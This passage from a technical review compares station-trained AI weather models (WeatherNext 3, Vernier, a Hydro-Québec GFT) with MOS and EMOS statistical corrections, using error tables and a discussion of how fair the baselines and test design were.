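Editing weights more directly has also not clearly outperformed simple corrections. In *Language-model agents map and edit the weights of climate emulators* (Pantiukhin, Kuznetsov and colleagues, 2026), AI agents supervised by humans searched for useful edits to weather and climate models. Pangu-Weather's forecasts grow steadily colder when the model runs on its own output. Changing 6,144 weights in its last layer reduced the average cold bias after 60 days from 2.09 to 0.78 K. For comparison, the researchers left the weights unchanged and added the same small amount of warming everywhere after each step. In ten-day forecasts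 for years outside the training period, this constant reduced the drift at least as much as the edit did.

They also tried to improve the ten-day forecasts of seven weather models. An edit had to lower the average error by at least 1 per cent without raising any single error by more than 0.5 per cent, and none met both conditions. The best edit for Aurora lowered its average error by 0.79 per cent. Pulling Aurora's unedited forecasts partway back towards the starting weather lowered the error by 4.15 per cent, though in a smaller test. Such damping reduces average error without adding any information about the weather.

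These were small edits chosen by analysis. Fine-tuning adjusts all the weights together on millions of readings, so the failure of these edits does not mean that fine-tuning would fail. But Pantiukhin and colleagues propose a standard that suits both, which is that a change to the weights should beat simple corrections and random changes without making other variables much worse.

### A comparison that would isolate the benefit

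Hydro-Québec could settle the question with the data it already has. Each test would start from the same untuned GFT and use the same sensor readings from 2016–2023, changing only what the readings are used to adjust.

| Version | Backbone | What the sensor data train |
|---|---|---|
| Raw GFT | Frozen | Nothing |
| Station regressions | Frozen | MOS or EMOS at each site, with regressions for ice |
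| Correction network | Frozen | One network for all sites, which uses GFT's finished forecasts |
| New point decoder | Frozen | A decoder that uses GFT's internal state |
| Full fine-tuning | Updated | The same decoder and the backbone |

Comparing full fine-tuning with the new point decoder would measure the benefit of changing the backbone. Comparing the point decoder with the correction network would show whether the internal state contains useful information missing from the finished forecast. A method such as WeatherPEFT, which updates only a small part of the backbone, could show how much of it needs to change. Applying the same regressions to ECMWF's forecasts would show whether the utility needs GFT.

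The corrections need an archive of GFT forecasts for the training years, which anyone with the model can easily produce by running it from old analyses. If GFT was originally trained on those years, its forecasts for them may be unusually good, and the corrections would be too small for new forecasts. The last part of the fitting should therefore use dates outside GFT's training data. Training another copy of GFT for just as long on gridded analyses, without the sensors, would show how much improvement comes from extra training alone, as Subich's control run did for GraphCast.

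The test should hold out some stations as well as some dates. It should also check whether a method has learned more than each site's usual bias. *Vernier* (2026), which presents a network that adds local detail to American forecasts, does this by comparing nearby stations. Suppose a ridge is 3 °C colder than a valley on one day, 1 °C colder on the next and 1 °C warmer on the third. On average it is 1 °C colder, and the difference departs from that average by −2, 0 and +2 °C. A method that always makes the ridge 1 °C colder predicts departures of 0, 0 and 0, so it gets no credit. A method that predicts −1, 0 and +1 has learned something about how the difference changes with the weather.

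For rime, the comparison should count icing episodes rather than hours, because 20 correctly forecast hours of ice in one storm are not independent successes. Every version, including the fully tuned one, should also receive a final calibration. If full fine-tuning still ranks the dangerous days better than a regression on temperature, wind and cloud water, miscalibrated probabilities cannot explain the difference, and the utility can weigh the improvement against the cost of retraining.

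## Station-trained AI models against MOS and EMOS in the United States, 2026

The Hydro-Québec study did not compare its model with MOS or EMOS. A 2026 test in North America made that comparison for two other AI models trained on station readings. Google's WeatherNext 3 is a global model with a station head, which predicts temperature and dew point for any location. Vernier comes from the Allen Institute for AI (Ai2) and three partner institutions. It takes forecasts from the High-Resolution Rapid Refresh (HRRR), the American model with a 3 km grid, and corrects them on a 100 m grid. Vernier is a form of post-processing because it leaves the HRRR itself unchanged.

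### Which weights the station readings changed

WeatherNext 3 runs up to 15 days ahead in six-hour steps and produces 64 ensemble members. At each step, the station head works as follows:

1. It takes the network's internal description of the weather at the start and end of the step, on a grid of about 10 km, and passes it through a small network that combines neighbouring grid points.
2. It interpolates the result to the station's location.
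3. It adds the station's height, whether the station is on land or at sea, and the time within the six hours.
4. A second small network turns these numbers into a temperature and a dew point.

Google tells developers that the model "trains directly on real-world weather station data", but the readings changed only the weights of the station head, not the whole network as they did at Hydro-Québec. According to the training schedule in Rasp and colleagues' appendix, training had ten stages and 591,000 steps. Only two stages, totalling 16,000 steps, used station readings, and in both the developers froze the backbone and every other output layer. The readings could influence the backbone only indirectly, through the ECMWF analyses that it learned from.

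Between those two stages, the developers trained the backbone for another 1,000 steps on longer forecasts and more recent analyses. For the production model, these included analyses from the new ECMWF version. The developers then attached the existing head to the updated backbone and trained the head further. A MOS equation needs similar refitting after an upgrade.

For tropical cyclones, they first trained new outputs on a frozen backbone, then unfroze it and trained the whole network on storm records. They do not explain why they kept the backbone frozen for stations. One advantage is that training on readings from thousands of thermometers in Europe and North America cannot then damage the forecast of the large-scale flow elsewhere.

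Early versions of the head had strong biases where stations were scarce, such as in the Andes, the Himalayas and some polar seas. The developers reduced these biases by adding 2,000 "pseudo-stations" an hour at random locations, with values taken from the gridded analyses.

The head has no station vector like the one Rasp and Lerch used in Germany, so it cannot learn that a particular thermometer always reads 1 °C too high. It also learned little about extreme local cold, because the developers dropped training readings that differed from ERA5 by more than 5 °C. This removed readings from faulty instruments but also some real ones from frost hollows. If ERA5 gives −4 °C for a grid cell and a hollow inside it reaches −10 °C, the head never trains on that reading.

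### WeatherNext 3 at unseen stations

Rasp and colleagues kept 5 per cent of the land stations out of training, then scored 2024 forecasts at the airports among them, using a version of the model trained on data up to the end of 2023. At short lead times, the station head's CRPS for temperature was up to 40 per cent lower than that of ECMWF's physical ensemble and up to 30 per cent lower than that of WeatherNext 2, Google's previous model. Errors at the training stations were only a few per cent smaller than at the unseen ones, so the head had learned something that carries over to new places.

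The baselines were weak, however, because the researchers interpolated the other models' forecasts to each station and adjusted the temperatures for height but applied no statistical correction. A fair comparison would use a correction that also works without local records. In Lakatos's German test, the best such correction lowered the temperature CRPS at withheld stations by about a fifth.

The head's 40 per cent gain is well above that, but it is the largest at any lead time, and part of it comes from a better weather model. The 5 per cent of stations were also a random sample, so many probably had training stations nearby.

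The developers, however, used wind readings only for evaluation, and WeatherNext 3's wind forecasts come from its ordinary gridded output. At the same airports, those forecasts improved on the earlier models' by only about 5 per cent, and only at short lead times.

### How Vernier corrects the HRRR

Vernier begins with a physical first guess and adds a learned correction:

corrected forecast = first guess + network(HRRR forecast, terrain, land surface, first guess).

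For the first guess, a simple wind solver adjusts the HRRR's wind to flow over and around the terrain on the 100 m grid. Temperature changes with height at a rate that depends on how stable the air is, and on a still night the rate can reverse, leaving valleys colder than the slopes above them. The researchers fitted a few constants to station readings. One multiplies the wind speed by about 0.4, reflecting how much stronger the HRRR's winds were than those the stations measured.

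The network has 129 million weights and no parameters for individual stations. It was trained on readings from 2017 to 2025 but uses none when forecasting. Besides the HRRR's temperature, humidity, wind, cloud and soil moisture, its inputs include 64 numbers per grid cell that summarise a year of satellite images. The satellite inputs mattered most. According to *Vernier*, leaving them out raised the wind error by about a fifth, which supports the finding of Sousa and colleagues that satellite data can describe a site. Further training with random noise and the CRPS turned the single forecast into an ensemble of 64.

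Training took 77 GPU-hours for the single forecast and about 230 more for the ensemble. Training the two copies of WeatherNext 3 took nearly 14 years of processor time, though on different chips and for a model of the whole atmosphere.

### Scores for January to September 2026

The Vernier team tested forecasts 3 to 48 hours ahead at 23,667 stations in the contiguous United States and nearby parts of Canada and Mexico. Their MOS equation was the simplest possible one,

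observed = a + b × HRRR forecast,

with the same quantity on both sides. They fitted it to data from 2017–2025 in three ways: once for all stations together, once per station, and once per station for each six-hour part of the day.

The EMOS version is a normal distribution around the MOS line, cut off at zero for wind. The HRRR is a single forecast with no ensemble spread, so the variance is the constant c from the full EMOS equation.

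The table gives the mean absolute error (MAE) and the CRPS, which are equal for a single-valued forecast. The MOS rows show the MAE of the regression and the CRPS of the matching EMOS forecast.

| Forecast | Wind MAE (m/s) | Temperature MAE (°C) | Dew point MAE (°C) | Wind CRPS (m/s) | Temperature CRPS (°C) | Dew point CRPS (°C) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Raw HRRR | 1.91 | 1.67 | 2.57 | 1.91 | 1.67 | 2.57 |
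| MOS/EMOS, one line for all stations | 1.05 | 1.71 | 2.26 | 0.83 | 1.23 | 1.66 |
| MOS/EMOS, per station | 0.72 | 1.55 | 2.09 | 0.54 | 1.11 | 1.51 |
| MOS/EMOS, per station and time of day | 0.68 | 1.43 | 2.03 | 0.51 | 1.03 | 1.47 |
| WeatherNext 3 | 1.32 | 1.26 | 1.46 | 1.10 | 0.89 | 1.03 |
| Vernier, single forecast | 0.73 | 1.19 | 1.52 | 0.73 | 1.19 | 1.52 |
| Vernier, ensemble | 0.67 | 1.18 | 1.52 | 0.46 | 0.83 | 1.08 |

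WeatherNext 3's error for wind was almost twice that of a two-coefficient regression. Its error was 12 per cent lower than the best MOS for temperature and 28 per cent lower for dew point, both of which its station head was trained on.

For wind, the MAE of Vernier's ensemble mean was 1.7 per cent lower than that of MOS, but the difference was not statistically significant (95 per cent confidence interval from 3.3 per cent lower to 0.1 per cent higher). Vernier's single forecast was 7 per cent worse than MOS. On CRPS, the Vernier ensemble beat EMOS by 9 per cent for wind, 19 per cent for temperature and 27 per cent for dew point. Some of this lead may come from the Vernier ensemble's spread, which varies with the weather. EMOS had no ensemble, so its spread could not vary in this way.

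The choice of baseline again affects how large the gain looks. Ai2's announcement of the model, *Introducing Vernier*, reports a 59 per cent cut in wind errors relative to the raw HRRR in a separate test at unseen stations. At stations with past records, the best MOS cut the HRRR's wind error by 64 per cent.

### Why two coefficients were enough for wind

Suppose a house and a hedge reduce the wind at a garden anemometer to 40 per cent of its speed in the open. On three days the HRRR correctly forecasts open winds of 2, 5 and 8 m/s, and the garden gets 0.8, 2 and 3.2 m/s. The forecast is on average 3 m/s too strong for the garden. Subtracting 3 gives −1, 2 and 5 m/s, which is correct only on the second day, and a negative wind speed is impossible. Multiplying by 0.4 gives the right answer on all three days. Shelter acts as a nearly fixed multiplier, so a regression can estimate it from past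 readings as its slope. This may be why regression improved Neilley and Hanson's wind forecasts while subtracting the bias made them slightly worse.

The multiplier also shrinks random errors. If the HRRR's forecast of the open wind is off by 2 m/s, the corrected forecast for the garden is off by only 0.8 m/s. The wind errors in the table are therefore low partly because winds at the stations are weak.

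Much of the correction was common to all sites. Fitting a single line to all stations reduced the wind error from 1.91 to 1.05 m/s, because most of the instruments stand lower or in more sheltered places than the standard 10 m mast in the open. Fitting each station separately reduced the error to 0.72 m/s, and adding the time of day reduced it by only another 0.04 m/s.

Volunteers' home stations and regional networks supplied 89 per cent of the wind readings, and airports less than 5 per cent. At the home stations, Vernier's single forecast cut the HRRR's error by 73 per cent, from 2.48 to 0.68 m/s. At airports, where instruments follow the open-site standard, it cut the error by 19 per cent, from 1.35 to 1.09 m/s. *Vernier* does not give this breakdown for WeatherNext 3, whose disadvantage may be much smaller at airports. Pilots and wind-farm operators need to know the wind over open ground,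 so a forecast that is accurate for a back garden would mislead them.

Fitting Vernier's wind to airport readings alone did not solve this problem. The error at unseen airports fell only from 1.14 to 1.12 m/s, and the forecasts for home stations became 1.5 m/s too strong.

WeatherNext 3 gives one wind for each 10 km grid cell, and its training did not adjust that wind to the instruments. Its winds were 0.59 m/s too strong on average. The test may have understated its MAE, because it averaged the members' west–east and south–north winds before computing the speed. As the early MOS developers found, this gives weaker winds than averaging the members' speeds, and weaker winds were closer to the instrument readings. The ensemble's wind spread was also only 45 per cent of what its errors required.

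The comparison did not include a regression on WeatherNext 3's own wind forecasts. Such a regression would probably remove much of the model's disadvantage, because its main fault is the kind that regression removed from the HRRR.

### Why the same regression did worse on temperature and dew point

A temperature error at one site can change from night to night, as it did in the hollow that needed a 4 °C correction under clear skies and none under cloud. If half the nights are clear, a MOS equation fitted to all of them with only the temperature forecast as input subtracts about 2 °C, leaving an error of about 2 °C every night. WeatherNext 3's head can use the model's description of cloud, humidity and wind, and Vernier receives the HRRR's forecast of them.

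Another of the team's baselines, a network that received the HRRR forecast but no detailed map of the land, suggests that the missing predictors matter more than local records. The researchers scored it only at stations left out of its training. The table shows how much this network and the best MOS each reduced the HRRR's error. The comparison is approximate because the two tests used different stations.

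| Quantity | Network, at unseen stations | MOS, at stations with records |
|---|---|---|
| Wind speed | 50% | 64% |
| Temperature | 17% | 14% |
| Dew point | 33% | 21% |

For wind, it helped more to know the site. For temperature and especially dew point, it helped more to know the weather.

The National Weather Service's MOS, which uses many predictors, would have been harder to beat. The test's MOS also used the same regression line all year and for every lead time. In Germany, extra predictors lowered the CRPS of local EMOS by 11 per cent with nine years of data. The same improvement here would lower EMOS's CRPS for temperature from 1.03 to about 0.92 °C, close to WeatherNext 3's 0.89 but still behind Vernier. For dew point, it would lower the CRPS to about 1.31 °C, still well behind both models. This estimate is rough because the German forecasts came from a different model and climate.

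The nine years of training data also covered three versions of the HRRR. After correction, the dew points for 2026 were still about 0.6 °C too low on average. At a smaller set of stations, the raw HRRR's dew points were 1.24 °C too low in 2017–2025 and 1.57 °C too low in 2026, so a correction fitted to the earlier years would have been too small. MOS also increased the temperature bias, from −0.06 °C in the raw forecast to −0.20 °C. A shorter or seasonal training period might have avoided some of this bias. Vernier was trained on the same years but had almost no bias in dew point, perhaps because its correction varies with the forecast weather.

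WeatherNext 3's lead over MOS may also come from a better underlying forecast than the HRRR's. The test did not include WeatherNext 3's gridded temperatures without the station head, or with MOS applied to them, so the head's contribution is unknown. Vernier and MOS, by contrast, both use the unmodified HRRR as their base model, and Vernier's ensemble mean beat the best MOS by 17 per cent for temperature and 25 per cent for dew point.

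### What differences between neighbouring stations reveal

The Vernier team tested how well forecasts capture differences between nearby places, such as a ridge and the valley beside it, because an average error does not show this. For pairs of stations 0.1 to 3 km apart, they calculated the correlation between the observed difference and the forecast difference. Taking differences cancels any error common to both stations. A correlation of 1 is perfect, and 0 means no relation.

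They then repeated the test after subtracting each pair's average difference, calculated separately for each six-hour part of the day, so that a fixed offset between two sites would not count toward the result. The table shows the correlation before and after this change.

| Forecast | Wind | Temperature | Dew point |
|---|---|---|---|
| Raw HRRR | 0.08, then 0.08 | 0.25, then 0.20 | 0.20, then 0.13 |
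| MOS, per station and time of day | 0.71, then 0.31 | 0.56, then 0.22 | 0.51, then 0.15 |
| WeatherNext 3 | 0.03, then 0.03 | 0.24, then 0.21 | 0.21, then 0.16 |
| Vernier, ensemble mean | 0.69, then 0.45 | 0.69, then 0.63 | 0.48, then 0.35 |

MOS did very well on the first version because each station's line contains its usual difference from its neighbours. What it can do on the second follows from its equation. Two nearby stations usually share an HRRR grid cell and so the same forecast x, and the difference between their corrected forecasts is

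(a₁ − a₂) + (b₁ − b₂) × x.

The first term is constant, so subtracting the average removes it. The second term changes with the forecast if the slopes differ. For example, if one anemometer gets 80 per cent of the open wind and its neighbour gets 40 per cent, their readings differ by 0.8 m/s in a 2 m/s wind and by 4 m/s in a 10 m/s wind. MOS can predict that change, so it kept a correlation of 0.31 for wind.

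For temperature, the correlation fell to 0.22, hardly better than the raw HRRR's, as expected if neighbouring thermometers have similar slopes. A regression on temperature alone cannot predict that a valley will be colder than its ridge on a clear night and warmer when it is windy. Vernier's correlation was still 0.63.

WeatherNext 3 had far lower average errors than the raw HRRR, but it scored about the same on differences in temperature and dew point between neighbouring stations. Its advantage over MOS must therefore come mainly from reducing errors that neighbouring stations share, such as air that is too dry over a whole county. The model distinguishes sites only by their height, whether they are on land or sea, and the weather around them. The test also used its published forecasts on a 5 km grid, where two close stations are nearly the same point. MOS was better at predicting the differences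 between neighbouring stations, so a regression fitted to WeatherNext 3's output at each station might combine the two strengths.

Local detail hardly affects the average error. Averaging Vernier's forecasts for unseen stations over 3 km cells raised its temperature error only from 1.28 to 1.34 °C, but lowered the correlation for temperature differences from 0.54 to 0.23. A user who needs one accurate number for a town may not need the 100 m grid, but a fruit grower deciding which field to protect from frost does.

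Vernier still underestimates how much the differences between nearby places change. In a test on unseen stations, the changes in its ensemble mean were 49 to 72 per cent as large as the observed changes for temperature, and 31 to 44 per cent as large for wind. The evidence also does not cover distances as short as 100 m, because even the closest group of station pairs were typically 670 m apart.

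Individual ensemble members matter to anyone who needs the weather at several places at once. With the pair averages removed, Vernier's members kept correlations of 0.31 for wind and 0.53 for temperature, compared with 0.09 and 0.06 for EMOS. But the team had drawn the EMOS values independently at each station, which removes the links between places. Ensemble copula coupling could not restore those links because the HRRR has no ensemble to supply the rank order. The Schaake shuffle could have used past readings instead, so this part of the test is unfair to EMOS.

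Rasp and colleagues found that the station temperatures from an individual WeatherNext 3 ensemble member tend to be too warm or too cold across the whole globe, and that this offset jumps at every six-hour step. They say averages and percentiles across the ensemble are still usable.

### How even the contest was

Vernier's developers ran the comparison themselves and chose how to set up the competing methods. They have released their code and report unfavorable results, including WeatherNext 3's win on dew point and the success of MOS on wind. But nobody put as much effort into tuning MOS as into tuning Vernier.

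The methods also differed in how many of the test stations they had past data from. MOS had records from almost every station, and Vernier had trained on most of them. WeatherNext 3 trained on about 20,000 land stations worldwide in 2024, fewer than were scored here in North America alone, so many of the test stations were probably new to it.

WeatherNext 3 may also have benefited from training on part of the test period. Its production version was trained on data up to 30 June 2026, two-thirds of the way through that period. Another version was trained only on data up to the end of 2025, and neither team states which one produced the forecasts for January to June. If the production version did, its temperature and dew point scores for those months are too good.

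All the scores are for the first two days of the forecast. The HRRR goes no further, so MOS and Vernier would need another base model to correct a forecast for next week, while WeatherNext 3 already forecasts that far ahead.

MOS also cannot correct forecasts for a place without a station record, except by using the line fitted to all stations together. The Vernier team separately withheld all stations in certain 50 km squares from training and scored forecasts at them in 2026. The ensemble mean reduced the HRRR's error from 1.97 to 0.81 m/s for wind, from 1.71 to 1.28 °C for temperature and from 2.53 to 1.56 °C for dew point. Most of the improvement therefore remained without local records, although the training data still included stations in neighbouring squares. When the researchers removed the whole of the Great Plains from training, Vernier's temperature error there was only 12–13 per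 cent below the HRRR's, compared with about 26 per cent below at withheld stations across the whole HRRR area, which had training stations nearby.
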